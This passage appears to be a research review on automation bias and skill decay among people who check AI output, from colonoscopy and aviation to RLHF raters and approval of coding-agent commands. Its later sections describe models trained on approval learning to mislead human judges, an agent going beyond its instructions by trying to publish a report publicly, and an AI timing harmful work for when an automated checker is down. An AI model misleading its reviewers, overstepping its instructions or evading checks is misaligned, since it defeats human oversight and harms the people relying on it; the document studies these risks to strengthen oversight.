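| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They had also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors took an average of two years to reach the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

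Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. This pattern would resemble the one in Rani and colleagues' study of news pictures, in which people did worst straight after using the chatbot and had largely recovered two weeks later.

A Japanese study counts against this explanation because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection did not decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The study was not randomised, and three years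 of experience may have offset a loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they say the studies differ too much in length, population and method for firm conclusions.

Detection rates also change for reasons unrelated to AI use. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Rates rose by four points at hospitals that got AI and fell slightly at those that did not, so a before-and-after comparison can show a decline even where doctors had no AI.

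The Polish result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that AI has deskilled doctors. If the effect is real, a drop in how carefully doctors look explains it better than a loss of skill does.

### From images to text

In a 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the polyps. Colonoscopists and readers of AI text are both looking for something rare and easy to overlook, and both may come to rely on the machine to point it out. Readers might likewise skim a report after a program has checked it.

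Unlike a polyp detector, a language model produces the errors, such as invented sources, that its users have to find. Improving the model therefore makes errors rarer, which can itself raise the share that readers miss, whereas improving a detector doesn't change the number of polyps. A polyp is also visible on the screen if the camera passes over it, but a reader can't tell that a date is false just by looking at it. The colonoscopy studies are therefore most relevant to errors that a careful reader can see in the text, such as contradictions.

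### What pilots forget

In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, though they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

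Margondai and colleagues regard aviation as the best-established example of how automation affects experts. Recognising a failed instrument is fairly similar to detecting errors in text, because the pilot has to notice that a believable reading is wrong. But Casner's team tested the pilots only once, so it is unclear how much of their weakness was skill decay and how much had always been there.

Practice does seem to matter for flying by hand. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. This is a correlation too, but differences in talent are unlikely to explain why recent flying was the better predictor.

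In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing a rise in handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying skills and was not well placed to know how often they flew by hand.

Some rules set a minimum amount of recent practice. To fly, an American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming work. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

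The takeoff-and-landing rule mainly exercises manual control, the skill that held up best in Casner's simulator. Practising abnormal events is closer to what the pilots found hard. A profession that tried to preserve error detection by counting hours of review could also fail to exercise the relevant skill, since a reviewer can spend all those hours approving sound work.

### Translators

Studies of deskilling in text-based work are scarce. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found none on the subject. Such research is more likely to appear in psychology or medical journals, so the search understates how much exists. Still, most of the studies of translators, doctors and programmers record what people miss on one occasion, and few follow the same people over time.

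Translators who correct machine output have an advantage over most readers of AI text because they can compare it with the original and see when the machine has dropped a "not" or a whole clause. Fluency may still make them compare less closely. In 2019 Masaru Yamada reported that student translators corrected a smaller share of the errors in Google's neural translations than earlier students had corrected in output from an older, clumsier system. The readers in Martindale and Carpuat's study, who lost little trust after a fluent mistranslation, did not know the source language and so could not check the translation against the original.

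A lower correction rate doesn't mean the finished translation is worse, because the newer system may have made fewer errors. Yamada also compared different groups of students, and the newer system's errors may have been harder to see.

Professionals do better when their job is to look for errors. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark every error in human and machine translations, with access to the original text and the whole document. The professionals clearly preferred the human versions. In an earlier evaluation of the same material, crowd workers had rated some machine translations above human ones. The two groups differed in both knowledge and method, so expertise may explain only part of the difference in results.

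### Doctors with wrong advice

In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with help from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw only correct recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

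The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, and those averages may understate its effect because they include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, more than 20 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show that the faulty advice made doctors worse than they would have been alone. Doctors who didn't know the answer and ignored the bad advice would still score lower than if they had been given good advice, because good advice would have helped them. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did have an unaided group, so it is better evidence that wrong answers do harm, though its participants were not experts. The trial also cannot show that any of the doctors had lost a skill, because it covered only a single session.

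### Programmers

Programmers can run code as well as read it, and tests catch many mistakes that reviewers miss. But tests often miss security flaws, because an insecure program often works perfectly until someone attacks it. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, several security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used a 2022 model far weaker than current ones, so its rate of insecure code is out of date, though the finding about false confidence may still hold.

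Code reviewers missed many flaws before AI wrote any code. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found them all, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. A company whose reviewers missed half the flaws in AI-generated code would need to know how many they used to miss in their colleagues' code before blaming AI.

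In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared reviews by experienced contractors with reviews by a model trained for the task. The model caught more of the bugs but also reported more problems that did not exist. The study shows how hard it is for people to find errors in AI-written code, but it does not show that their ability declined, because nobody had tested the same contractors before they began using AI.

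Margondai and colleagues conclude that the evidence on software engineers consists of industry records and self-reports, and that there is no causal evidence yet. If industry records show more duplicated code or more lines rewritten soon after they were written, reviewers may have become careless, or companies may now produce more code than they have time to review. Shen and Tamkin's quiz did isolate an effect of AI, but the effect was on how well people learned an unfamiliar library.

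### Lawyers and invented cases

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over the brief that cited six non-existent cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. People in Liu and Zhou's log study also made the mistake of checking a doubtful answer with the chatbot that had given it.

A lawyer can look up a case in any legal database in a minute or two, and using a chatbot doesn't take away that ability. Invented citations in court are therefore much stronger evidence of low effort and overtrust than of lost skill.

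Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps an online list of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. The list grew from a little over 100 entries in May 2025 to more than 500 by the end of that year. Many of the people who submitted this material were representing themselves and had never learned to check a citation as a lawyer would.

The number of entries is the product of four quantities, and only the third concerns error detection:

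entries = filings written with AI × share with an invented case × share in which the filer misses it × share that a court notices and someone lists

The values in this table are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Share in which the filer misses it | 50% | 50% |
| Share noticed and listed | 10% | 30% |
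| Entries | 10 | 60 |

The list grows sixfold, although the AI makes half as many errors and people are exactly as good at catching them as before.

AI use has grown. In surveys by the American Bar Association, the share of lawyers who reported using AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Across all occupations, 21% of American workers did at least some of their work with AI by late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier, according to Pew figures that Margondai and colleagues cite. Detection of invented citations has probably grown too, because after the first scandals judges and opposing lawyers had a reason to look up every citation, and journalists had a reason to report what they found. Lawyers may also have become less careful. Testing that would require taking a random sample of filings from several years, checking every citation and recording how much of each filing AI had written. Even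 then, the study would miss invented cases that lawyers removed before filing.

Invented cases are easier to catch than some other errors. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that specialised legal research tools from two large publishers gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions. Some of those answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer who only checks that the case exists would miss this error, because catching it requires reading and understanding the judgment.

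### What workers say about their own thinking

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI at work. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Participants also said that less of their thinking went into producing material and more into checking and combining what the AI had produced.

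These answers are about effort, and a worker could report thinking very hard and still overlook an invented source. Less effort may also be reasonable for some tasks, such as writing a polite email to a supplier. The participants chose their own examples, about three each, so the survey could not establish whether the AI's answers were right or whether anyone missed a mistake.

People also misjudge their own performance. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. But these experts were wrong about work they had just done, so workers' answers in surveys could also be wrong, whether they say AI has dulled their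 thinking or sharpened it.

A second survey from 2025, by Michael Gerlich, found that people who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, and that the link was strongest among the youngest. Margondai and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. People who dislike analytical work may hand more of it to AI. They also compare such findings with older worries about calculators. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. That is some reassurance about skill in general but little about error detection, since a calculator is almost never wrong and its users don't need to learn to catch its mistakes.

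### Does expertise protect?

Expertise seems to help considerably without making people safe. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows how often they chose the right category:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
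| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI suggested the right category. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the category right, but they still got it wrong more than half the time. A clinic that checked its radiologists' accuracy only on cases the AI got right would therefore not know which of them could catch its errors.

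Specialists have the clearest advantage when the error is a false fact in their own field. The advantage shrinks when the wrong figure is close to the right one, as the Moses illusion suggests, and it may disappear just outside their speciality.

Knowledge helps with omissions too, since an experienced lawyer expects a penalty clause and may notice that a summary has none. It should also help with faulty inferences that depend on the subject, such as crediting a treatment without considering how patients usually recover. It helps very little with invented references, since no scholar knows every paper in a field. Looking references up protects better than knowledge does, so a careful assistant could catch more invented ones than a professor.

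Caruso and colleagues found that experts are about as prone as novices to miss something because it is rare. Experts can also be overconfident. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The two groups scored about the same, 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access must have overlooked or rejected much correct advice, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did. A doctor who dismisses most of an AI's suggestions will catch many of its errors, but her patients will lose the benefit of its correct advice.

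## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI depends on people finding errors at three points. People rate the answers companies use to train a model, review finished texts before using them, and approve the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks themselves, for example by running commands on a computer.

| Task | What the person sees | What follows from a missed error |
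|---|---|---|
| Rating answers for training | One or two answers, often for only a few minutes | The model learns that such answers are acceptable |
| Reviewing output before use | A finished report, summary or program | Someone acts on the error |
| Approving an agent's actions | One command at a time, in the middle of other work | The action goes ahead, and it may be impossible to undo |

Most of the experiments and professional records concern people checking AI output before they use it. Rating outputs and approving actions raise further problems, because ratings influence which errors people see later, and a user may have to approve hundreds of actions a day.

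### How training on approval can hide errors

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

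Raters give a chatbot's answer a lower rating when they notice an error, so training makes those errors rarer. Errors they miss don't lower the rating. If a feature such as a confident tone or an invented statistic hides errors and also raises ratings, training makes that feature more common.

This can lower the share of errors that people catch even if the people stay the same. In this invented example, raters always catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones:

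| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share caught | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 55% | 45 |
| After, with fewer obvious errors | 10 | 50 | 32% | 41 |
| After, with more subtle errors too | 10 | 70 | 29% | 57 |

The second row describes a better model and the third a more misleading one, but the hit rate is nearly the same in both. A company that tracked only its raters' hit rate could not tell which had happened. It could check whether the raters themselves had changed by giving them a fresh sample of the old model's answers.

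*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early test of what raters miss. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

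| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6, 12 and 14 errors in about 50 to 60 answers each, so the rise in the right-hand column could be due to chance. The gap between crowd workers and researchers in the last row is much too large to be due to chance.

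Low effort probably explains part of the gap. Workers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence to look for seven kinds of error in each pair of answers. At the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes a pair.

People tended to give higher overall quality scores to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such scores could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, did sound more assertive than another model with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

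### A disputed experiment on misleading models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how people judged the output of two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it.

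| | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved. They answered about half the questions correctly, so a person who approved every answer would have been wrong about half the time. The people in the first row were wrong more often than that, which means they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on this material, not just more lenient.

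Lower effort doesn't explain the change. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The model's outputs had changed. The trained model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that people wrote. One passed all of a reviewer's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

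*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since raised serious criticisms of the training set-up. It reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the passage at all. With no way to learn which answers were correct, the chatbot could only learn to sound right. In the paper's rerun of the original set-up, the chatbot gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

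Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or the programming task. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

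In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers defended the design as realistic, arguing that many companies cut long texts to save computing power and that human raters have no time to check long references. They are right about the raters. The judges had three minutes for passages of roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. But the design also hid most of the passage from the chatbot, which removed any reward for learning the truth. A company that wanted correct answers would try to avoid that.

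The human results hold despite the critique. People approved more wrong answers when a model had learned to sound right, even though their skill and effort had not declined. It is unknown how often ordinary training produces such models, and both studies used models that are now far out of date.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before running most commands. Users could turn these requests off, and experienced users did so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reprinted, describes this shift as a gradual accumulation of trust. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience,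 from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns.

Anthropic's own summary describes this as a change of method, in which people stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. That can be sensible. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes 30 seconds, a user would spend more than eight hours, on average, to catch each dangerous command. That time is well spent if the command would erase a company's database, but not if it would erase a temporary file.

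The usage figures can't show whether people chose well. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned requests off have to interrupt it. Interruptions should therefore rise as more people turn requests off, even if they watch no more closely than before. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the rise small. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change in approvals may come from people adjusting an inconvenient default setting. People who disliked the agent may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Most importantly, the figures don't include the share of harmful actions that users stopped.

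*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. During the task, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop happened within a single session, so fatigue or habit could explain it, but loss of skill could not. The drop accounts for little of the overall failure, since testers missed about 83% even at the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have read it. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people might take more care at work.

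Anthropic was testing its own product and reported no false-alarm rates from this experiment, so the sensitivity of both the testers and the automated check is unknown. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Those 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the check might do worse on actions that nobody noticed.

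Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in 100 were dangerous. Users' responses to the agent's plans for whole tasks are more informative, because they reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but people clearly do push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

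Having people review plans while software checks routine commands may therefore use their attention better. But reviewing plans won't catch harmful actions that aren't in them. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

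Auto mode became the default for many users in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user. Errors are probably more common then, which should make people more alert to them. But the user may not have followed the session and may be out of practice at judging commands.

### When the automated checker fails

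Gan and Gan model this problem for any organisation that checks work with both people and software. In their model, human skill fades without practice, practice costs money, and the organisation chooses how much skill to keep. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation keeps less of it.

In the model, a reviewer draws on general evidence that anyone could use, on trained skill and on the checker. If these sources are independent, their contributions add up when each is measured as the square of d′ (how well it separates faulty work from sound work):

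d′² = general evidence + human skill + checker

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of errors caught is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentage. In the illustration, the general evidence adds 0.25 to the square of d′. An organisation with a weak checker, which adds 2.25, keeps human skill that adds 5.12. The total is 7.62, so d′ is 2.76 and the organisation catches 86.8% of errors.

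The organisation with the strongest checker (16) keeps human skill at only 0.48 and catches 99.3% of errors. With as much skill as the first organisation, it would catch about 99.9%. Paying for the extra skill seems pointless, since it would add only about half a percentage point. With the weak checker, the same difference in skill raises detection by about 34 percentage points.

The order reverses when the checker stops working. This table shows the share of errors caught in the simulation:

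| Checker | While it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented settings, and nobody has observed them in an organisation. The length of a period is also unspecified. The organisation with the strong checker would mostly recover within about two months if a period were a week, but it would be exposed for most of a decade if a period were a year.

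Skill declines in the model without anyone being complacent. The managers foresee the loss and accept it because it lowers their expected costs, even though they bear all the harm from missed errors. Their choice is reasonable on average. Over a long run that includes failures of the checker, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%.

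The average is not very reassuring if errors cluster when the checker is down. A software update might disable the checker and introduce faults at the same time. An attacker could wait until the checker fails, when the organisation with the strong checker would miss 78.5% of errors. An AI system trying to get harmful work past its reviewers might do the same, although the model doesn't cover a system that also chooses which kinds of error to make.

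An organisation could instead set a minimum detection rate for when the checker fails, such as catching at least half of all errors. In the illustration, this raises costs by about 15% with the strong checker and not at all with the two less effective ones. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors the most exposed organisation catches from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill, but people then have to recheck far more sound work.

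A promise to retrain reviewers after the checker fails doesn't keep their skill above the required minimum, because training takes time. Suppose that reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and that retraining starts to help only in the fourth period after the failure. To stay above the minimum until then, they need about 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37 times the minimum skill when the checker fails.

The conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that skill fades without practice, which is well supported for some tasks but not established for checking text. The second is that people and checkers supply independent evidence that can substitute for each other. But some tools make expertise more useful, for example by showing a specialist details that a novice could not interpret. A better tool of this kind could be a reason to keep more experts. Gan and Gan propose testing the main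 prediction by introducing a checker to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it over time, but no such study exists yet.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 14 requires that the design of these systems allow people to oversee them effectively, and that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

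These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent if an automated part of the system became unavailable. The two articles also don't set a rate at which overseers must detect errors. A company could give its staff a course on automation bias and assign them to approve decisions without learning what share of errors they catch.

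Completing a course is weak evidence of competence, since training in AI use didn't fully protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from faulty advice. Aviation and nuclear rules require recent practice as well as training.

A measurable version of the European duty would state which errors the overseer must find, what share of them, and what false-alarm rate is acceptable. The organisation would then test its overseers on new cases, both with and without the usual automated checks, and plant errors where real ones are too rare. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90%, but it would be too small to detect a slight decline from one period to the next.

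Testing one organisation at a time may also miss a shared weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that many organisations in health care and other critical sectors may buy the same AI system, and a single fault would then affect them all. Hospitals that planned to borrow each other's experts when a checker failed could all need the same few people at once.

### AI critics

Another response is to give reviewers an AI critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's work. Confirming a fault is often easier than finding it. A reader who would never have looked up the 40th reference in a report can quickly check whether it exists once a critic flags it. A critic also doesn't get tired, or bored when errors are rare. Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands at about the same rate throughout a session, while people got worse at blocking them.

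There is some evidence that AI critics help people find errors. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, including flaws the writers had put in to mislead. In McAleese's study of code review, people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems, so the human reviewers were useful mainly for rejecting false alarms.

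In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a related method in which two models debate a question and a person judges. The judges couldn't read the story the question was about, but they saw the models' arguments and quotations from it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. This is encouraging for cases where a reviewer can't read everything, though debate may work less well when a quotation can't settle the dispute.

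Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance for reviewers, apart from the one by Saunders, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Success on artificial errors may not carry over to real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the wrong outputs of Wen and colleagues' own model.

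The main worry is that people come to depend on the critic instead of the first model. They have to trust the critic when it reports no errors, which can lead to automation bias. If developers train the critic on human approval, it could also learn to write convincing criticisms instead of correct ones, just as a chatbot trained the same way could learn to give convincing answers.

Shared mistakes make this worse. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 errors. A critic that catches 90% of them leaves 10. If the critic instead misses 40 because it shares the first model's false beliefs, and catches 90% of the other 60, 46 errors remain. The reader has even less reason to look for them, because both models agree.

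People don't necessarily catch what an automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused six of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands it missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. With only six more commands caught, having a person approve actions after the check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

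Developers can make a checker more independent by limiting what it sees. Anthropic's automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, letting the check read the agent's messages and the output of its tools made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Human reviewers could likewise look at a command or a source before reading the AI's argument for it.

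One could use Gan and Gan's model to measure whether a reviewer and a critic complement each other. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 alone and a critic with a d′ of 2.0 alone should together reach √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5 if their evidence is independent and the reviewer uses all of it. A combined score of only 2.0 would mean that the reviewer added nothing, either because both missed the same errors or because the reviewer deferred to the critic.
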